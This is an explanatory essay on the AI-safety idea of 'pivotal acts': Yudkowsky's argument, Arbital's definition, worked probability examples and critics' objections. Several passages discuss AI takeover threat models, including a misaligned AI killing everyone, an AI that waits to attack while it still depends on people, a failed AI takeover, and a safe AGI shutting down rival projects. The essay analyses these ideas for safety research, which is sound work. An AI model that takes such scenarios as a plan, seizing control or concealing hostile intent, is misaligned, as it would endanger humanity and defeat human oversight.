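# Pivotal acts in AI safety strategy: what counts as one, and what the GPU-destruction example is for

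## The problem a pivotal act is meant to solve

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that moves the world from a course likely to end in catastrophe to one likely to end well. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He uses it to ask anyone with a proposal for safe AI how they would use the safe system to stop somebody else from building an unsafe one. The question is compelling only to people who share his view of how advanced AI is likely to arrive, and many researchers share only parts of it.

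Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at human level or above. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even when it is powerful enough to do otherwise. An existential catastrophe is an event, such as human extinction, that makes a large negative difference a billion years later. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips on which companies train and run most AI. Engineers first designed them to draw images for video games, and people all over the world now own them in enormous numbers.

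In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky sets a standard for alignment that is far short of perfection. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one pivotal piece of engineering with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks anyone who managed that could probably get the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort, because nearly all of the difficulty is in achieving anything better than certain extinction. When he calls alignment hard, he means that developers are not on course to meet even this standard.

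### A few actors first, then many

Yudkowsky laid out the reasoning on 5 September 2021, a few minutes into a text conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. MIRI set up the chat channels and later published the logs. In Ngo and Yudkowsky the argument runs roughly like this:

1. At some point AGI becomes possible, and then it becomes possible to scale it to dangerously superhuman levels. Yudkowsky spoke of turning up an "intelligence dial". When Ngo asked what that meant in practice, he answered that it meant letting the program run for more steps, over more GPUs.
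2. In the best case there follows a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have AGI. They are few enough that they could all decide not to turn the dial too far.
3. After that, too many actors have the code. Any one of them can destroy the world by turning the dial up, whether or not it wants to.
4. So if humanity is to survive, somebody has to use the period in step 2 to do something that prevents step 3 from ending in disaster.
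5. Humans apparently can't do this unaided, or they could go and do it today. The first actors therefore have to do it with their AGI, and they have to align that AGI well enough that it does the job without killing everybody.

The period in step 2 is already an optimistic case, in which "a lot of other social difficulties" have gone away. Yudkowsky didn't calculate its length, and the argument doesn't much depend on the exact figure. The period only has to be too short for ordinary research and politics to make AGI safe in everyone's hands.

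Three days later, Ngo summarized the argument: the first builder of AGI must align it to some extent, avoid scaling it past the point where the alignment fails, and use it for a pivotal act that prevents others from scaling theirs that far. He also wrote in his draft that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected to the word "will", replying that he was describing the present course and that people could still change it.

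In a preface of November 2021, Yudkowsky also asked readers not to present anything in the conversation as his main idea, since he picks his points to suit the doubts of whoever he is talking to. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, met the same complaint when he drafted a newsletter item that opened with Yudkowsky's "main argument", as the log of their conversation shows. The five steps are therefore safest to treat as one argument that he tried on one sceptic. *AGI Ruin* later repeats the argument with slightly different numbers.

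Step 5 is a reason to build a modest kind of AGI. If the first builders need their system for one job, they should choose the job that calls for the least dangerous abilities, and build something that does that job and little else. Such a system is called a Task AGI, a general AI built to carry out limited tasks for its operators rather than run the world by its own judgement. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Pivotal act* lists some things a limited Task AGI might do that would count as pivotal acts. It might prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences, at least for a while, or copy human minds into software and run them at speeds closer to an AI's, so that they could work on alignment without the rush. He offered his best-known example, melting all GPUs, as a gauge of the power required and never as a plan.

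### Why one careful builder is not enough

A safe AGI that merely behaves well does not stop other developers from building dangerous ones. This is why people at MIRI talk about ending the "acute risk period", the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. Nate Soares uses the phrase in his notes on the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, which he moderated.

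Suppose that $n$ groups are able to build dangerous AGI, and that each has an independent probability $p$ of making a fatal mistake. The chance that none of them makes one is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 10 percent, humanity's chance of survival is 90 percent with one group, about 53 percent with six, and about 12 percent with twenty. These numbers are invented, and real groups would not be independent, since they would copy one another's safety methods and mistakes. But for any fixed $p$ above zero, the chance of survival in this model falls toward zero as $n$ grows, and the first group cannot stop that decline just by being careful itself.

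Three things could halt this. Alignment could turn out to be easy enough that even careless groups manage it, which would make $p$ tiny for everybody. The knowledge or the hardware might not spread, which would keep $n$ small. Or a failure might be survivable, in which case the formula measures the wrong thing. Yudkowsky assumes that none of these will come true by itself, so a pivotal act is a way of deliberately making one of them true.

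Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that if all powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. Actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power would become able to build AGI. Only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would lift the deadline.

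### Which steps people reject

Ngo complained during the first conversation that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default". The complaint has some merit, because asking which act will save the world assumes that the world won't be saved without one. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed to work within the framing for the time being, and Yudkowsky conceded that it touched a real crux. He thought many people are optimistic because they believe less dangerous uses of AGI would be enough.

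Ngo granted that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looks very hard, but he was less sure that humans would ever have to do it, because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work by then. He thought an AI might become far better than people at research while still lacking large-scale goals and the ability to pursue them for long. He saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without doing much to pursue goals of its own. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and that problems as hard as alignment require something deeper and more general. He compared this to driving, where a system trained to drive red cars very well will also have the basic ability to drive blue ones, because a learning process that finds one skill has more or less found the other. He thought that the first methods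 to work would not produce a narrower system and that there would be too little time to find others, though he did not call such a system impossible in principle.

Shah disagreed for a different kind of reason. He accepted that an AI able to produce world-changing plans must reason about consequences, and that such reasoning is frightening when it serves a bad goal. But in the log of Shah and Yudkowsky he gives two reasons for being more hopeful. Imperfect safety measures might hold up to the level of intelligence at which a pivotal act becomes possible. He also thought it "non-trivially probable" that an AI's goals would come out good enough to avoid existential catastrophe without much alignment effort. If only the first reason is right, the earliest builders can perform their act more safely than Yudkowsky fears, but they still have to perform it, because later builders will make AI too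 intelligent for the imperfect measures to keep safe. If the second is right, $p$ is low even for careless builders, and most of the reason for a pivotal act goes away.

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent less time on the claim that many others will soon catch up. Ngo said he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics and about how much time would separate roughly human-level AGI from AGI that threatens everyone. Yudkowsky put that gap at less than five years. In the second conversation, Ngo named two ways the spread of AGI might slow. Countries might monitor all potential AGI projects so closely that the United States and China could run a joint project without suspecting each other of racing in secret. Or somebody might produce evidence of the danger strong enough to frighten the key decision-makers into holding progress back.

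Yudkowsky dismissed both. He answered that any monitoring governments would agree to would be too weak to prevent the end of the world once the know-how had spread, and that countries "in history books instead of fantasy" would not agree to anything stronger. He also argued that an AI able to supply such compelling evidence would be practising superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst ability to try to align. Ngo and Yudkowsky then left geopolitics alone because both had more to offer on how minds work. That is a pity, since much of the urgency comes from this step, and Yudkowsky supported it with a judgement about states without working through a case. Nuclear weapons are one precedent on the other side. Physicists have understood them for some eighty years, but only a handful of states have them, largely because the materials are difficult to make and fairly easy to watch.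 Whether AGI would be more like enriched uranium or more like software that anyone can copy is an empirical question, and the answer could change as chips get cheaper.

Another assumption is that one failure would be fatal. Most engineering advances by failing and trying again. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that this stops working at the "first critical try", the first time anyone operates an AI intelligent enough that a misaligned one would kill everybody. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure at that point. He adds that a deadline with unlimited safe retries, or a single try with unlimited time, would be an enormous threat by historical standards, and he thinks AGI involves both limits.

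AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course and effects of AI, disputes his most dramatic image of the failure, in which everyone on Earth dies in the same second. It argues that an AI that did this in something like present-day society would probably doom itself as well. If that is right, a capable AI that still needs people to keep its power and machinery running has a reason not to attack them yet, and humans might get some warning. The objection is only partial, because an AI that miscalculated could still kill everyone, even if it doomed itself too.

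One commenter under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a later post about the term, doubted that safety comes from single decisive moves. The commenter argued that a nuclear power plant is safe because its designers intervene at many points and add layers of defence to stop one failure from spreading. The commenter also expected developers to want alignment more as their systems grow stronger, since aligned systems should perform better, but did not claim that this incentive would be enough. Another participant answered that AGI is a new kind of event, and that people can't use a rule of thumb about complex systems to tell when they have reached an exception to it. The power-plant comparison also seems to depend on the plant's operator being able to install every layer, whereas nobody can install them at every AGI project, least of all a careless one.

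Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, accepts that humanity may be on a dangerous path and may need to pivot, but he rejects the conclusion that this takes one decisive act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that many people and institutions could achieve the pivot through many separate acts, which would require more coordination but might involve less extreme risk-taking.

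### How the word got its present meaning

The term is older than the 2021 conversations. It appeared in 2015 on Arbital, a website of reference entries where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas about alignment. At that time, "pivotal" described any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, for better or worse. The first event on the list was an unaligned AI taking over the universe, followed by beneficial events such as a drastic enhancement of human intelligence.

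The broad sense of "pivotal act", which included both good and bad events, caused confusion in conversation. Someone who asks how hard pivotal acts tend to be wants to know how hard it is to save the world, and destroying it is probably much easier. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor rewrote the Arbital entry to match how researchers had already begun to use the term. Arbital now uses "pivotal act" only for good acts, "existential catastrophe" for the bad events, and "astronomically significant event" for both. Yudkowsky was already using "pivotal act" in the good sense when he talked to Ngo that September, but older texts need some care because a "pivotal event" in a text from 2016 may well mean the end of the world.

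Few people seem to have used the term much in its first years. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* dates wider discussion to around 2020 and the term's rapid spread to the release of the MIRI conversations in late 2021. *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, brought the idea to many more readers as one item in a list of reasons for despair. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people picked up the term from context without ever reading the definition, and some had begun to apply it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades.

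## How to test whether an action qualifies

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Nobody can check that directly, so the entry also gives a more usable standard: a pivotal act upsets the current gameboard, either by settling a win, meaning a good long-term future, or by drastically raising the probability of one. The billion-year horizon is mostly there to exclude actions that do enormous good this century but would make no difference by then, because an unaligned superintelligence would undo the good and kill everyone who had benefited.

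### Why the term has a guard

The entry also includes a request not to stretch the term, which makes it a "guarded" term. Another entry, *guarded definition*, gives an example of why a term might need this protection. Alice wants an evolutionary biology programme to fund her study of people buying food in supermarkets. She argues that this is natural selection because shoppers are part of nature and they select things. Bob and his colleagues switch to a narrower phrase, "ecologically natural selection", so that they can keep discussing birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then claims that supermarkets are a case of that too, Bob has no term left for his subject.

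Grant money also gives people a reason to stretch the term "pivotal act". Suppose a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity starts offering grants for "AI safety". A researcher could work on how to make something smarter than its makers safe, a daunting problem on which they might make no progress. Or they could write a paper on driverless trucks putting truckers out of work, which they know they can finish. If somebody objects that unemployed truckers do not threaten the species, the researcher can argue that the paper is still relevant because unemployment could slow economic growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries would find it harder to avoid an arms race in AI.

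Yudkowsky calls this a bait and switch, because the researcher wins attention with the danger of superintelligence and then works on something else. He admits that the daunting problem may be too hard, but says that even then the trucking paper would be the right choice only if nobody could find a neglected problem that deserved the money more. He expects that without a guard against this switch, funders will end up paying for research that universities would have done anyway.

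He is just as strict about which bad events count as existential catastrophes. If robotic cars all malfunctioned at once and ran down pedestrians, it would be horrific and might influence later AI development a little, but he would not count it as one because humanity would carry on.

The entry on guarded definitions describes stretching such a term as an unusually strong discourtesy, and some readers dislike this etiquette. One commenter under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objected that nobody can make a thing rude by declaring it so, because rudeness depends on wider agreement than a handful of people can supply. Another asked how a field can keep any precise technical terms if surrounding arguments can blur their meaning, and suggested a polite request in place of the charge of discourtesy. A third thought the phrase was too catchy and that a duller one, such as "gigayear benefit",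 would have needed less protection. The objection to the etiquette seems fair, but it doesn't remove the reason for guarding the definition, since even a judge who ignores the etiquette has to distinguish a world-changing act from a merely useful one.

### Four questions, in order

Arbital has no checklist, but Yudkowsky's arguments there amount to four questions. They are easiest to apply in this order because the first three need few numbers and rule out most candidates.

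1. What happens if nobody performs the act?
2. Does the act change that outcome directly, or is it one input into a large pool with many others?
3. Is the best strategy after the act different from the best strategy before it?
4. How far does the act move the odds of a good outcome?

Whether an act is pivotal depends partly on the default, meaning what would happen without it. If the chance of a good outcome by default is $P_0$, no act can add more than $1-P_0$. That limit is nearly 100 percentage points for someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, but only five for someone who puts $P_0$ at 95 percent, in whose view hardly any act could be pivotal. So two people can agree on exactly what an act would do and still disagree about whether it is pivotal. The default also has to include what other people would have done. If a rival team would have produced the same result a month later, the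 act only makes that result happen a month sooner.

The trucking argument fails on the second question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that truckers' unemployment accounts for 5 percent of a change in growth, growth for 5 percent of a change in hostility between countries, and hostility for 5 percent of the change in the danger of an arms race. Then truckers' unemployment accounts for $0.05^3$ of the change in that danger, or one part in 8,000. Yudkowsky says that many strained arguments for calling something pivotal contain a step like this, in which the act contributes to some general good, such as economic growth or mathematical progress, that has many other sources. The test is how much the act contributes relative to those other sources, so an act that supplied most of the good would pass.

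These arguments also come with a feeling, which the entry *Strained argument* compares to someone reaching across a cliff and not quite making it. Alice sees a man sawing the lock off a bicycle. Bob suggests that the man owns it and has lost the key, which is unlikely but possible. When Alice asks what the man will do if she takes his picture, Bob, by now plainly trying too hard, says he might run away because he has a phobia of cameras. The feeling proves nothing by itself, but it is a good reason for a judge to go back and count the maybes the argument depends on.

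Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* helps with the question about strategy. It requires any proposed alternative to building aligned AI to be easier or safer than the easiest pivotal form of the alignment problem, and to open a clear path to victory if it succeeds. Only the second requirement bears on whether an act is pivotal. Ease and safety help to decide whether anyone should choose the act, and an act could be pivotal but far too difficult to attempt. Someone who claims that an act is pivotal should be able to say what people would do next that they could not usefully do before. If they would go back to work on the same problems under the same deadline, the act is not pivotal.

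### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky explains the odds by comparing AI research to dealing cards from a deck one at a time. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are bad ones, and the far more numerous other cards are ordinary AI developments such as chess programs and voice assistants. Dealing continues until an ace comes up or some special card stops it.

Suppose that each card has a chance $a$ of being an ace, and that a share $q$ of the aces are red. For simplicity, let both numbers stay the same throughout. For the game to end in a win on card $k$, the first $k-1$ cards must all be something other than aces, and card $k$ must be a red ace. Adding up the chances for every possible $k$ gives

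$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-a)^{k-1}\, a\, q = q.$$

The $a$ has dropped out of the formula. The first ace arrives after ten cards on average if one card in ten is an ace, and after a thousand if one in a thousand is, but with $q$ at 10 percent, humanity wins 10 percent of the time in both cases. The speed of dealing isn't in the formula either, so dealing 1 percent or a hundred times more slowly delays the result without changing the odds. This assumes $q$ stays fixed. If alignment researchers raise $q$ while the dealing goes on, slower dealing does help, which is why people dispute whether delay can count as a pivotal act.

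Companies can sell any number of voice assistants without making general AI any less possible, while research continues to produce more powerful systems. The formula therefore rules out the common argument that companies will build voice assistants instead of general AI because consumers want them.

A pivotal card changes $q$ a great deal. Yudkowsky's example is a card that moves the red share from 10 percent to 90 percent, which raises humanity's chance of winning by 80 percentage points before anyone has drawn an ace. He contrasts this with a card that moves the red share from 50 percent to 51 percent, which he calls highly desirable but not pivotal. "Highly desirable" is, if anything, an understatement. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, so an act can be well worth doing without being pivotal.

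Another special card, a joker, permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace. It would certainly matter on the scale of a billion years, but it rules out the red aces as well as the black ones, so, as Yudkowsky notes, it would not necessarily be good.

A safe Task AGI is not a red ace. It belongs with the ordinary cards unless its operators use it to change the deck.

Yudkowsky doesn't say where, between one point and eighty, an act becomes pivotal. A critic commenting on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complained that the term "introduces an artificial and confusing discontinuity in the space of actions", and also rejected the assumption that many small changes generally don't add up. Simple arithmetic supports the critic, because eighty acts worth one point each would do as much as the card that moves $q$ from 10 to 90 percent. Yudkowsky partly concedes the point, writing that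 he sorts acts by kind only because nobody can put solid numbers on their effects. The cut-off is therefore a rule of thumb, and it works well at the extremes. For an act that someone thinks is worth 15 or 20 points, stating that estimate and the default behind it is probably more useful than arguing over whether to call the act pivotal.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

In the example Yudkowsky works out most fully, nobody solves alignment. He imagines a "behaviorist genie", an AI that carries out instructions and can build molecular nanotechnology but cannot model human minds in much detail. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, quickly and with as little error as possible, and the genie finds a way to do this without simulating whole brains as tests. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster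 than normal.

For these researchers, a century passes in about 3.65 days of outside time. Three months, the shortest head start that Yudkowsky allowed the first builders of AGI, would give each researcher 2,500 years. In one calendar year the fifty would do 500,000 researcher-years of work. A government could in principle buy the same total by hiring half a million ordinary researchers for a year, but none of them would have more than a year to follow an idea, find out that it was wrong and start again. Yudkowsky stresses that the uploads' work is serial and unrushed. Some problems can only be solved through a long sequence of steps, each depending on the one before, and adding people does little to shorten the sequence.

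Without uploading, the same fifty people would think at the same speed as their competitors and have to hurry. The genie's contribution is essential rather than one among many, because there would be no uploads without it. Strategy changes completely, since people who had to build the fastest thing they could hope to control can now stop and check their work. Yudkowsky thinks the extra time alone could plausibly make the difference between an AI that achieves close to all of the future's possible value and one that achieves close to none.

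He acknowledges that the researchers might still fail. Uploading them counts anyway, because the definition covers acts that drastically raise the probability of a win as well as acts that secure one. In the card analogy, uploading them corresponds to the card that turns most of the aces red.

The example assumes something about alignment research. Fast minds help most if the work is mainly thinking. If it also requires experiments on computers that run at ordinary speed, an upload would experience a one-day experiment as a 27-year wait, and a month-long training run as a wait of more than 800 years. Uploads could plan each experiment carefully, but they could not speed it up. Someone who thinks alignment depends heavily on trial and error should therefore expect a smaller shift in the odds than Yudkowsky does, though perhaps still a large one.

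### Sorting the cases

Arbital lists events of each kind but gives a reason for only a few. Most of the reasons below come from applying the four questions to each event.

| Event | Class on Arbital | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement that makes the best enhanced humans significantly smarter than the smartest people without it | Potential pivotal act | It creates minds that would not otherwise exist, and they might solve alignment |
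| A Task AGI uploads humans and runs them at speeds closer to an AI's | Potential pivotal act | It gives researchers time that their rivals lack |
| A Task AGI prevents all hostile superintelligences | Potential pivotal act | It keeps the black aces out of play, even if only for a time |
| A Task AGI designs or deploys nanotechnology | Potential pivotal act, on one condition | Its operators must have a direct route from the nanotechnology to another pivotal act |
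| A cure for cancer | Not significant on this scale | It saves many lives and leaves the alignment problem where it was |
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Not significant on this scale | It adds to mathematics and also leaves alignment where it was |
| A very expensive way to add 5 IQ points, unreliable for people who are already very smart | Not significant on this scale | It does little for the people most likely to solve alignment |
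| A billion dollars made on the stock market | Not significant on this scale | The money joins a large pool, and no particular plan follows from it |
| Robotic cars put professional drivers out of work | Not significant on this scale | It is one influence among many on the economy |
| Gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 | Borderline | It raises the average enormously and the maximum not at all |
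| World government with powerful monitoring of "dangerous" technologies | Borderline | The effect depends on what the monitors look for and how long they last |
| An unaligned AI takes over the universe | Existential catastrophe | It settles the game as a loss |
| A detailed brain scan reveals the brain's algorithms and quickly leads to unaligned AI | Existential catastrophe | It puts a black ace on the table |

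The brain scan example shows the risk of judging an act by its technology. Uploading also requires detailed brain scans, yet it is at the opposite end of the table. Uploading gives a few chosen researchers time to think, whereas in the brain scan example somebody learns how the brain computes and soon builds an AI on the same principles without having aligned it.

The three events that involve human intelligence show what Yudkowsky is looking for. Minds well beyond today's smartest people are like the uploads, because nobody else could supply them. An unreliable 5 points at great expense adds almost nothing. The gene therapy falls in between. IQ tests are usually scaled so that about 9 percent of people score above 120, so the therapy would raise the other 91 percent and make people at that level about eleven times as numerous. Those already above 120, presumably including most people who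 work on alignment, would gain nothing directly. Most of the benefit would come through larger pools of scientists, officials and voters, which normally counts against an act. But few things could enlarge those pools so much, and it is hard to be confident that the effect on the odds would stay small.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the non-pivotal events, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has now happened. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He found it with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two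 organisations that work with Lean certified the proof a day later.

Mathematicians have good reason to be excited about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a great many other results hold only if it is true, as Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* explains. The effects are smaller outside mathematics. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, published before anyone had verified the proof, describes the hypothesis as having no immediate practical applications. The morning after the announcement, AI developers still had the same competitors and the same unsolved alignment problem.

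Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* covers this case in an invented conversation about an AI that only confirms theorems. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. Alice says it could advance mathematics generally, perhaps by more than humans could manage in two hundred years. Bob replies that if MIRI had always had such a machine, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own would be ahead by "maybe a week or a month", because most of its work is thinking up the right theorems. That estimate covers only MIRI's kind of research. People who hope to prove software safe might gain more, but they would still need somebody to identify a theorem whose proof would make AI safe.

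Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and a system with that ability might still do other things that matter far more than this theorem. The proof is also evidence of how capable AI has become. In terms of the deck, though, learning that an ace may be close does not change how many of the aces are red. If the news alarmed governments into stopping the development of dangerous AI, the stop would be the candidate for a pivotal act, and the proof would be one of many things that led to it.

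#### World government with monitoring

A world government that monitored dangerous technologies would do well on the early questions. By default, many separate actors can build AGI, and such a government would restrict them directly. Strategy would also change, since people who had been trying to persuade rival companies and states would work on keeping the monitoring effective instead. It is less clear how much the odds of a good outcome would improve. The government might watch for engineered viruses but overlook AI, or its monitoring might catch large projects but fail once small ones became dangerous. It might also collapse after twenty years without any progress on alignment. The closest current proposal, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is more modest and would rely on coordination among all relevant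 companies and governments.

Such a government could also last, in which case the two wordings of the definition could give different answers. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that events other than existential catastrophes can have effects that persist on astronomical timescales, and that the coming century might lock in particular values, institutions and distributions of power. If so, a world government might make a large difference a billion years later without doing anything about AI, and that difference could be harmful if the wrong people ran it. To judge whether it would be a pivotal act, we would need to know what its inspectors look for, who controls them, and what anyone would do with the time gained.

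## Where the definition is disputed

Raemon, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* partly to complain that people were applying the term to plans whose main effect is delay. A world government that held back AGI for twenty years, for example, would still leave people to decide what to do with that time. Comments on this post and two later ones raised other cases that the Arbital definition either leaves open or classifies differently from the way people use the term.

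### Delay

One commenter under Raemon's post replied that a delay of a few years can qualify if it comes with a second component, a way to turn those years into a good outcome. For example, six years of protection would be enough if somebody had a plan that would secure a win as long as humanity survived for six years after AGI arrived. The alternative is a delay that lasts as long as people need, for instance until they have solved alignment completely. The commenter preferred this open-ended kind, which covered all the examples they had seen from Yudkowsky, because plans to do something very novel within a fixed number of years often go wrong. Raemon agreed. When he had raised the missing component with people who called mere delay pivotal, the idea seemed new to them.

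Some invented numbers show how much depends on that component. Let $P_0$ be the chance of a good outcome today, $r$ the number of percentage points by which the chance rises in each year of delay, and $T$ the length of the delay in years. Then, as long as the total stays below 100 percent,

$$P(T) = P_0 + rT.$$

Suppose the chance that AGI goes well starts at 10 percent, and an act delays AGI by five years. If progress on alignment raises that chance by 1 percentage point a year, it reaches 15 percent, which is a worthwhile gain but far from pivotal. If progress raises it by 16 points a year, the same delay brings it to 90 percent, which is pivotal. At 1 point a year, reaching 90 percent would take eighty years, so anyone who expects slow progress on alignment needs a delay that lasts through several generations of politicians.

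A constant $r$ is probably unrealistic. Another commenter's usual example of a pivotal act was delaying AGI by ten years and using the time to solve alignment. They expected alignment to be much easier once researchers know what AGI looks like, but not so easy that OpenAI could solve it within the roughly six-month lead they thought it had at the time. On that view, $r$ is small now and large later, so ten years gained just before the first AGI are worth far more than ten years gained long before it.

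The rate could also be close to zero, or negative. Yudkowsky and a reader disagreed mostly about $r$ when they discussed the extreme case of destroying every chip factory on Earth. Yudkowsky called it big but not pivotal. He argued that a generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let them build AGI on the old chips, and it wasn't obvious to him that the world would be in a better position. The reader replied that if AI were otherwise going to kill everybody within six months to two years, ten more years would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

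Yudkowsky's point about algorithms deserves some weight, because a delay that lets cheap methods spread also lets more groups build AGI. If the number of groups in the earlier example grew from six to twenty during the delay, each group's risk of a fatal mistake would have to fall from 10 percent to about 3 percent to keep the overall risk the same.

Whether a delay counts also depends on how long it lasts. In the comments on a 2023 post by Johannes Mayer, *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, one reader suggested a system that destroys the world's GPUs once and then shuts down. Another answered that this wouldn't count, since people would make more GPUs, and that the prevention has to continue until the situation is better. But somebody must also be able to end the delay once people know how to build aligned AI, or humanity loses most of the value of its future.

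### Time pressure inside the winning project

Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024) that people who stop their competitors might not gain time to think. The argument so far has assumed that they do.

He makes the most favourable assumptions he can. A group of people has been enhancing its own intelligence in stages, trying each new version of the method on only a quarter of the members in case it has side effects. They build a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from every rival project, and keeps them all calm and sane for as long as they care to work. If a majority votes for it, this AI will let them launch a "Sovereign AI", one that acts on the world by its own judgement. A majority can also take away the vote of any member whose enhancement has gone wrong. A popular design for the Sovereign AI already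 exists, and they plan to study it at leisure.

Then the most recently enhanced members notice that the method has changed their values. The others could discover this at any time and disenfranchise them. If they wait, they lose their say in how the final AI works, but launching early carries some risk that the design has an undiscovered flaw. They are also the most advanced members and probably the most persuasive, so they may well talk the others into a quick vote.

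Cederborg takes hidden flaws seriously because one went unnoticed for years in a prominent proposal. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. One version, which settles disagreements through a kind of parliament, turned out to give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the most to those who want to do the most harm. Cederborg considers the result far worse than extinction. He doubts that people who are good at building an AI that pursues a chosen goal will also be good at noticing that the goal is bad, just as engineers who can put a man on the moon may not know how the project will affect society.

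In a less exotic version, without uploads, ordinary citizens control the limited AI and can launch a Sovereign AI with a two-thirds majority in a referendum, but the majority in favour of one design is shrinking. If its support stands at 70 percent and falls by half a point a year (I invented these figures; his case has none), it has less than seven years before it can no longer launch that design.

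Cederborg admits that every detail makes his scenario less likely. But one plausible path is enough to show that nobody should count on having the time, and he has found one. It is much harder to tell how often anything like it would happen. Some of the pressure comes from the voting rules he chose for the scenario. A rule against any launch in the first thousand years would relieve it, provided no majority could repeal that rule.

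Cederborg's original title for the post, *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, also set off a small dispute about the definition. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another commenter, Martin Randall, pointed out that Arbital counts uploading fifty researchers as a pivotal act even though they might still fail. Wentworth agreed. The definition concerns the odds of a win, and buying time matters only as a way to improve those odds.

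Cederborg still changed the title, because the old one implied that launching the limited AI was good. Removing the rivals makes extinction less likely, but also makes it more likely that somebody will succeed in building an AI with a terrible goal. If that outcome is worse than extinction, the launch may not be a positive act, however much time it gains.

### Whether an AI has to do it

Arbital's definition does not require an AI, and its list of pivotal acts includes enhancing people until the smartest are well beyond anyone today, which biologists might manage without AGI. In conversation, though, people often use the term to mean using a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects. Cederborg collected examples from a single debate, in which Critch and the blogger Scott Alexander both seemed to him to use it that way, and Yudkowsky seemed at least to accept that preventing all rival projects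 would count.

The habit of treating pivotal acts as a job for AGI comes from a belief about what is feasible. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if humans could end the danger from AI unaided, they could go and do it today. Someone who thinks humans could do it without AGI can still use the definition.

Mayer complains that people who hear the term assume every pivotal act involves letting a powerful AI loose on the world, and object that nobody should do that. He writes that a global institution that regulated AI effectively would count, and so would eating ten bananas in sixty seconds, if that somehow stopped anyone from ever deploying a misaligned AGI.

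He thinks almost every route ends with somebody having a great deal of control, since the aim is to keep the world out of any state in which misaligned AGI can arise. In his view, people who prefer regulation tend to overlook how much control it takes for regulation to succeed. His exception is an article so clear and so contagious that everyone who read it would find it practically impossible to build misaligned AGI by accident. The control would then come from what its readers understood, without any central party holding it.

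When a commenter pressed him, Mayer added two conditions. The article's contents would have to reach everyone who might build such an AI by accident, now or in the future, and none of those people could want to build one deliberately. He thought the article might work even without the second condition, by winning enough support for effective regulation. This would be extremely hard for an article to achieve, and the example is more useful for showing what the definition permits than as a practical proposal.

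Another commenter under Mayer's post proposed a grimmer case, while stressing that they were not recommending it. A plainly misaligned AI tries to take over the world and narrowly fails, killing between tens of thousands and millions of people. The major powers are so shocked that they ban all further AI development and use military force to discourage other countries from breaking the ban. The commenter argued that durably changing many people's minds could be enough to count as a pivotal act. Mayer replied that governments would probably try to develop their own AGI, perhaps because they thought everyone else was rushing to do so, and he put the chance of such a ban at probably less than 10 percent. He would call a plan pivotal if it could reliably produce the ban, but he didn't think this one could.

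### Who decides what the term means

The reader of Raemon's post who denied that a private group can declare it discourteous to stretch a word also objected to the Arbital entry's reference to what "AI alignment researchers" mean by the term. The reader was about 95 percent sure that this meant half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Another complaint was that the entry introduces synonyms, contrasting terms and deprecated terms within a few paragraphs, as though the vocabulary had a long history. The reader felt that someone was trying to control their thinking on the subject, stopped reading, and decided to keep using "pivotal act" the way they heard other people use it.

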